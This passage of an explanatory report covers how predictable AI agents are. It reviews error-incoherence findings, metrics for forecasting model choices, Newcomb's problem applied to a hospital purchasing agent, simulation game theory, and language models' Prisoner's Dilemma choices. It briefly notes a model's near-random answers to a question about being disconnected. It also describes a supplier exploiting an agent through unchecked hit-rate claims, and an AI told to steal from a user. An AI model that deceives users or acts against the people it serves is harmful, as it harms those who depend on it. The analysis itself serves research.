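Error-incoherence depends on accuracy too. If an agent succeeds with the same probability on every task, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy. Such an agent scores 0.5 if it is right half the time and 0.95 if it is right 95% of the time, even though its mistakes follow no pattern in either case. So a more accurate model can score as more incoherent even if its errors are no less patterned.

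The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), and SWE-bench (agents fixing bugs in real software). They collected at least 30 answers or runs per task.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, for every frontier model and task they measured. Long reasoning usually goes with hard questions, so they also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent, although the two groups were almost equally accurate. The same was true of runs with more actions on SWE-bench.

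Raising a model's reasoning budget, the user-set limit on how much it may reason, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between long and short runs on the same question.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Results for Google's Gemma 3 models were similar, but Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest questions.

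On the hardest questions, both bias and variance fell as models got larger, but bias fell faster, so a larger share of the remaining errors was random. Accuracy also rose fastest on these questions, and higher accuracy can by itself increase error-incoherence. On the easy questions, wrong answer keys may explain some of the opposite trend. The researchers assume the keys contain no mistakes, but a strong model that keeps giving the right answer to a question with a wrong key would appear to make a consistent error.

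The researchers conclude that advanced AI's failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They limit this conclusion to cases where the training goal matches what people want. If it doesn't, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve.

Averaging several answers from o4-mini on GPQA reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. An agent usually can't do this with actions such as placing an order, because it can't undo them and try again.

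### Whether more capable models are easier to predict

The answer depends on the measure.

| Measure | More capable models | Reasoning models or longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC and Winkler's score of an assessor, familiar test (Pacchiardi and colleagues) | More predictable than weak models, but AUROC falls slightly with accuracy among the strong ones | Not tested |
| Predictably valid region (Pacchiardi and colleagues) | Larger for the most accurate models | Not tested |
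| AUROC of an assessor using ADeLe's demand ratings, new benchmarks | 0.83 for GPT-4o | Less predictable, at 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Outcome consistency (Rabanser and colleagues) | Often no better than small models | No significant gain in overall consistency on τ-bench |
| The agent's stated confidence (Rabanser and colleagues) | Better calibrated, with a higher AUROC on τ-bench but not on GAIA | No significant gain on GAIA |
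| Error-incoherence (Hägele and colleagues) | Less random errors on easy questions, equally or more random on hard ones | More random in longer runs, slightly less with a larger budget |

Predictability improves most clearly between weak and moderately strong models. An assessor can find some pattern in the failures of a model that answers most questions correctly, but not in the lucky guesses of one that answers few correctly. Among strong models, this improvement mostly disappears. Their easily predicted failures are gone, and the remaining ones either occur on tasks similar to those they solve or vary from run to run.

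Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models more reliable on average, while Hägele and colleagues found longer reasoning more incoherent. Both findings can be true because the first study compared different models and the second mostly compared runs of the same model. Reasoning training could make a model better overall while its longest runs remain its least repeatable. For the purchasing agent, this suggests that an unusually long run is a warning sign even if the agent rarely makes mistakes.

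Most of these studies measure success and failure, so they give little direct evidence about choices without a right answer. Hägele and colleagues include a small amount of such evidence. Answers to open-ended questions about AI safety varied more between runs when the reasoning was longer. On one multiple-choice question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample. Hägele and colleagues picked this example because it was among the most variable, so it shows only that a capable model's choices can be close to random.

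## What a Newcomb-style predictor of an AI agent needs

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, is a choice without an agreed right answer. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already studied the agent and forecast its choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows these rules and that the predictor is usually right, but it can't change what is in the boxes.

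Two theories of rational choice disagree about what the agent should do. Evidential decision theory ranks each option by its expected payoff given that the agent takes it. Most one-boxers leave with the million and most two-boxers leave with $1,000, so one-boxing ranks higher. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. The choice can't change what is in the box, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever is inside, so two-boxing ranks higher.

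The hospital's purchasing agent could face a small version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose a supplier sends a contract with a sealed clause. The agent can waive an audit of the invoice or demand one, which is worth $500 to the hospital whatever the clause contains. The clause contains a $10,000 rebate if the supplier predicted that the agent would waive the audit, and is blank otherwise. Waiving the audit corresponds to one-boxing.

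### How good the forecast has to be

Let M be the amount that may be in the opaque box and K the amount in the clear one. Let a be the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing given that the agent one-boxes, and b the probability that it forecast two-boxing given that the agent two-boxes. Then

expected payoff given one-boxing = aM

expected payoff given two-boxing = (1 − b)M + K

The first is larger when

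(a + b − 1)M > K

The forecast's informedness is a + b − 1. It is 0 if the forecast has no relation to the choice and 1 if the forecast is always right. With $1,000,000 and $1,000 in the boxes, the evidential case for one-boxing needs an informedness above 0.001, or a hit rate above 50.05% if the predictor is equally good at forecasting both choices. Neal (2026) derives the same hit rate in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The supplier needs an informedness above 500/10,000 = 0.05, or a symmetric hit rate above 52.5%.

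Only the ratio of K to M matters, so a predictor with weak forecasts can compensate by raising M relative to K. If the supplier's informedness is only 0.02, waiving the audit is still the better choice on evidential grounds when the rebate is above $25,000.

In 1992 Shafir and Tversky gave 40 people a Newcomb problem with 20 points in one box and either 250 points or nothing in the other. They said that a computer program, which didn't actually exist, had predicted each person's choice, and that 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of two-boxers. Those figures imply an informedness of 0.75, well above the threshold of 0.08. Of the participants, 65% one-boxed. Afterwards Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule, based on each person's answers to earlier questions, that would have been right for 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. The rule's informedness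 is therefore 0.41, which is probably an overestimate because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

The formula can favor one-boxing in cases where few people would do it. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.9, the informedness is 0.1, a hundred times the threshold. One-boxing doubles the chance of the million from 10% to 20%, but the agent gives up a guaranteed $1,000 for a box that is empty 80% of the time. Neal wonders whether even supporters of evidential decision theory would take that gamble.

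### Why hit rate misleads

Suppose an agent one-boxes 95% of the time. One predictor always forecasts one-boxing. A second predictor has a = 0.96 and b = 0.36.

| | Always "one-box" | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 93% |
| Informedness | 0 | 0.32 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.30 |
| Expected payoff given one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $960,000 |
| Expected payoff given two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $641,000 |

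The first predictor has the better hit rate, but it would have filled the box whatever the agent did, so there is no evidential case for one-boxing. With the second, the expected value of one-boxing is $319,000 higher than that of two-boxing. The constant forecast also scores at chance on AUROC and kappa. For a predictor that outputs only a choice, not a probability, AUROC equals (1 + informedness)/2.

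A predictor designed for high informedness also needs a different rule for turning probabilities into forecasts. Suppose 80% of agents belong to a group that one-boxes 5% of the time, and the other 20% to a group that one-boxes 40% of the time. Two-boxing is more common in both groups, so forecasting it for everybody gives the best hit rate, 88%, but an informedness of 0. Forecasting one-boxing for the whole second group lowers the hit rate to 84% but raises informedness to 0.53.

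The general formula shows why. Let w(i) be the share of agents in group i, q(i) the rate at which they one-box, f(i) the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for them, and q̄ the one-boxing rate over all agents. Then

informedness = Σ w(i) f(i) (q(i) − q̄) / (q̄(1 − q̄))

The predictor should forecast one-boxing for every group whose members one-box more often than the average agent, even if most of them two-box, because each such group adds to the sum. The threshold is the overall one-boxing rate, here 12%, instead of 50%.

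Neal's version also requires the same hit rate for one-boxers and two-boxers. In his example the second group one-boxes 55% of the time instead of 40%. Forecasting the more common choice in each group gives hit rates of a = 0.73 for one-boxers and b = 0.89 for two-boxers. To equalize them, the predictor has to forecast one-boxing for all of the second group and a random 14% of the first, which makes both rates 0.77. This lowers informedness from 0.63 to 0.54, so equalizing doesn't help a predictor that only has to meet the threshold.

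A predictor could also fill the box with probability equal to its forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, informedness then equals their Brier skill score against always forecasting the overall rate. In the example with rates of 5% and 40%, informedness is 0.19, compared with 0.53 for the sharp rule.

### What the agent knows about itself

These figures describe the predictor's record over many agents or many prompts. An agent that reasons evidentially needs the probabilities given everything it knows when it chooses, which can be very different. Neal counts a Newcomb problem as genuine only if, given the agent's choice, nothing else the agent knows should change its estimate of whether the forecast was right.

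His example uses agents that choose at random. Half of them one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor tells the two groups apart perfectly. It forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, so a and b are both 0.8 and informedness is 0.6. But an agent that knows it belongs to the first group knows the forecast was "one-box". The forecast is then certainly right if the agent one-boxes and certainly wrong if it two-boxes. Informedness for that agent is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so it may as well take both boxes.

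The same thing can happen with the purchasing agent. Suppose small and large orders are equally common, and the agent waives the audit on 90% of small orders and 10% of large ones. A supplier that forecasts from order size has an informedness of 0.8 over the year. But on any one large order, the supplier forecasts an audit whatever the agent does. If the agent knows its own habits, its choice on that order is no evidence about the clause.

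Suppose instead that one of Neal's randomizing agents doesn't know its own habits and thinks it is equally likely to belong to either group. If it one-boxes, there is an 80% chance that it belongs to the first group and that the box is full, so informedness is 0.6 again. Neal shows more generally that agents who don't know which of the predictor's categories they belong to can rely on its overall record in their own case. Language models may often lack this knowledge, since Blandfort and Pawar found that models forecast their own tendencies poorly. An agent with access to a log of its past choices would gain this knowledge, and the forecast would then no longer influence its choice if it reasons evidentially.

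A forecast that is the same for every agent can still be informative to an agent that doesn't know what the forecast is. In Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor makes one forecast for everybody, based on what most agents do. If an agent knows that 95% of agents make the same choice but has no idea which, it should think that its own choice matches the majority's with probability 0.95. Informedness is then 0.9 from the agent's point of view, but 0 for an observer who knows the majority's choice. Either everyone finds the million or nobody does, so two-boxers in any one population are always $1,000 richer than one-boxers. Neal uses this case to argue for two-boxing in the standard problem as well, at least when the forecast is based on statistics about groups.

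Neal also argues that an evidential reasoner who doesn't know its category takes one box, but would take both on learning its category, whatever that was. He thinks such an agent should take both boxes straight away. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, replies that these are different problems, because the choice is evidence of what is in the box only until the agent learns its category. Either way, whoever runs the predictor has a practical reason to publish its record and keep its method secret.

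An agent's private knowledge usually makes the forecast less reliable but not useless. Neal considers a predictor that is right 70% of the time and an agent with a private trait that only 20% of participants share. If the agent starts with no idea how the trait affects the choice, it should put the predictor's chance of being right at about 56%, compared with 73% for an agent in the majority. The minority's informedness is 0.12, which passes the supplier's threshold of 0.05 but would fail if the audit were worth $2,000.

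### Copies and random draws

Neal argues that forecasting humans almost perfectly would require simulating their thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. He points out that an AI running on an ordinary digital computer is much easier to forecast, because a predictor could copy its state, run the copy in the same artificial environment, and get a perfect forecast.

Running a copy of a language model to predict its action works only if the copy gets the same random draws. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals an agent's probabilities, from pure-strategy simulation, which reveals the action it will draw. Pure-strategy simulation lets a player win every game against a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors at random, while mixed-strategy simulation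 gives no advantage.

Rerunning the purchasing agent on a fresh seed is mixed-strategy simulation. If the agent waives the audit with probability q, a single rerun ends in a waiver with probability q, whatever the agent does in the real run. So a is q, b is 1 − q, and informedness on that order is zero. More reruns give a better estimate of q, but informedness stays at zero. If the rerun uses the same seed and the software removes the other sources of randomness, one rerun gives an informedness of 1. The hospital could do this on its own machines, but the supplier couldn't.

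Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, work out what happens when the forecast costs money and the other side knows that it is possible. In their example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000, but the company may have told it to steal everything. Without a forecast, she expects theft and walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to learn what the AI will do, there is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, with these features:

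- The company orders the theft 7% of the time.
- Alice tests the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly.
- Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

The company can't be perfectly honest in equilibrium, because Alice would then stop paying for tests and the company would be tempted to steal. If the test gets cheaper, thefts become proportionally rarer, but Alice tests just as often. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the ability to simulate helps only the simulator. It can hurt both sides if cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

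The result changes if the test shows only probabilities. In the later study's version, Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice. Each of them gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses $100,000 if it doesn't. A test costs her $2,000. After paying for a test, she will trust any robot that cooperates more than 100/120, or about 83%, of the time, because she then expects to gain more than by refusing the deal. Bob therefore sends a robot that only just passes. Alice's expected gain from trusting it is too small to cover the $2,000, so she doesn't test and no deal is made.

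Kovařík and colleagues make the deal viable again by letting Alice trust the robot partially, with a smaller gain if it cooperates and a smaller loss if it doesn't. Bob's robot now has to cooperate about 88% of the time for Alice to trust it fully rather than partially. This leaves her enough profit to pay for the test if it is cheap. A supplier that can only sample a rented model is in Alice's position and would do better with a range of order sizes than with a single large deal.

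A rehearsal may also change the agent's own reasoning. If the predictor runs a faithful copy, the agent can't tell whether it is the copy or the original. A copy's choice does cause the box to be full or empty. Neal shows that, if the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the original to do well, causal decision theory favors one-boxing by $499,500. More generally, if s is the probability that the agent is the copy, one-boxing is better when

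sM > (1 − s)K

With Newcomb's amounts, s only has to exceed about 0.001, and with the supplier's it has to exceed 0.048. So a predictor can influence an agent that reasons causally by running faithful copies of it, but not by relying on statistics. Neal cautions that the right decision for an AI may differ from the right decision for a human. The supplier's copy would lack the hospital's instructions, so the agent could probably tell the rehearsal from the real order.

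The calculation is more complicated if the predictor runs the agent several times. If it runs three copies and follows the majority, each copy affects the prediction only when the other two disagree. Neal finds that the best policy in this case is to two-box about once in 6,000 choices, which earns eight cents more on average than always one-boxing.

### Agents that learn from the payoffs

An agent may learn what to choose by trial and error instead of by reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners that estimate the reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability of each action but not which one the agent will sample. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 points with probability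 p, and the clear box always contains 5.

The agent earns 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p points on average, so the best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10 points. But at any p, two-boxing earns 5 points more than one-boxing, because the box's contents depend on the policy and not on the action drawn from it. A learner that tries both actions therefore earns more when it two-boxes, and it learns to two-box more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the learner's average falls towards 5 points.

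Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner explores every action forever and settles on a policy, every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only constant two-boxing meets this condition. A learner that stops exploring can get stuck on one-boxing, which is the better outcome here. The theorem doesn't cover every training method, and developers mostly train language models in other ways, but an agent that has learned from many small deals of this kind may well demand the audit every time. The supplier could then easily forecast its choice but would have no waiver to reward.

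The paper gives a realistic example of the same pattern. In a trial where a self-driving car is randomly assigned to drive carefully or aggressively each day, careful driving looks best because other drivers don't know which day it is. Once other drivers learn that the cars are always careful, they cut in front of them.

### How language models respond to a stated similarity

The predictor's record has no effect on an agent that ignores it. The most direct evidence on language models comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that each player faces a Newcomb problem, with the other player's choice serving as the prediction.

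Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 points each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. A partner's cooperation adds 2 points to a player's score, and the player's own defection adds 1, so evidential reasoning favors cooperation only if informedness is above 0.5. If each player cooperates half the time, they have to make the same choice more than 75% of the time.

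Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models that their similarity to the other player was between 0% and 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of them, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

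The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player, which is the causal argument. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% and then less often as the score rose further. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected throughout. Anyone building a predictor therefore has to know how a particular agent reasons before expecting a good record to change that agent's choices. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding, from its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models had attitudes more favorable to evidential decision theory.

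The models were poor at judging whether a score deserved any weight. The researchers told them that the similarity score came from one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, Newcomb-like problems and expert-level questions, but which test they named made little difference. Two of the tests were sequences of random die rolls and coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B recognized these scores as noise, and when the random score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

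Models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. Their answers to the expert-level questions had low agreement rates, and when players received similarity scores based on those rates, they earned an average of 1.02 points, close to the payoff for mutual defection. When the models instead scored their similarity after reading each other's answers and explanations, the average payoff rose to 1.62.

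For a predictor, claiming a good record may therefore work about as well as having one, at least with the models tested. This could harm the hospital, whose agent could waive a valuable audit because a supplier advertised a hit rate that nobody had checked, or one that came entirely from always forecasting the same choice.

### What each metric tells this predictor

A forecast of exact text is worth the least, because the supplier doesn't care how the agent phrases its reply.

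Success forecasts are not much more useful, because Newcomb's problem has no agreed right answer and the supplier doesn't know which choice the hospital's instructions favor. A large predictably valid region or a high score on ADeLe's scales therefore doesn't show whether the agent will waive the audit.

Asking the agent in advance is easy, but the answer is suspect. An agent that expects a rebate for waiving the audit has a reason to say it will waive it. Neal makes the related point that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from how they act when the money is real.

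The entropy of the choice, as opposed to the wording, sets a ceiling on the predictor's performance. If q(i) is the probability of one-boxing on prompt i and q̄ is the average, the highest informedness that anyone can reach over all prompts without the seed is

(average of |q(i) − q̄|) / (2q̄(1 − q̄))

An agent that waives half of its audits has a ceiling of 0 if every decision is a coin flip, and a ceiling of 1 if it always waives the audit for one half of its orders and never for the other. The supplier can't tell from a high ceiling which option the agent will take.

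When the predictor uses a surrogate model, the surrogate's agreement with the agent measures how well it forecasts the agent's choice. The raw agreement rate has the same flaw as hit rate, but Cohen's kappa is positive exactly when informedness is positive. Similarity on other tasks is weak evidence of agreement on Newcomb's problem, because two models can agree on science questions and still differ on Newcomb's problem, as GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash differ on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

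A probe can forecast an agent's choice directly, but it must do so before the boxes are closed. Neal requires that the agent have ample time to deliberate after that, so a probe that reads the agent's reasoning forecasts too late. A probe on the prompt is early enough, but it can't predict choices that the agent settles at random during its reasoning.

The most useful test measures how well a cross-trained model, a classifier trained on past choices, or reruns of a copy can forecast the choice itself, and reports a and b separately. Existing results suggest that Newcomb's threshold is easy to pass on some choices. When GPT-4o forecast whether Llama would abandon an answer under pressure, it was correct 76.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Since that baseline implies that the two outcomes were equally common, informedness was about 0.53. But that figure covers many prompts. Measuring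 how much informedness would remain for an agent that knew its own rate on each prompt requires comparing forecasts on repeated runs of one prompt, where informedness would be zero for a predictor without the seed.

Estimating b takes many records when the choice is rare. If the agent demands an audit on 5% of orders, 200 past orders contain about ten audits. An estimate of b from ten cases has a standard error of about 15 percentage points when b is 0.36, so the supplier couldn't be sure that informedness exceeds its threshold of 0.05.

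The records also have to come from agents that believe the stakes are real, and announcing a hit rate can change the behavior being predicted. Neal proposes a procedure for human participants that would also apply to AI agents. The predictor tells a sample of participants that it has a certain hit rate, observes their choices, and calculates the hit rate it could have reached on those choices. If this is lower than the announced rate, it announces a lower rate to a new sample and repeats this until the two match. The predictor has to deceive the first samples, because the rate it announces to them isn't yet true. Once the rates match, it can tell later participants the truth.
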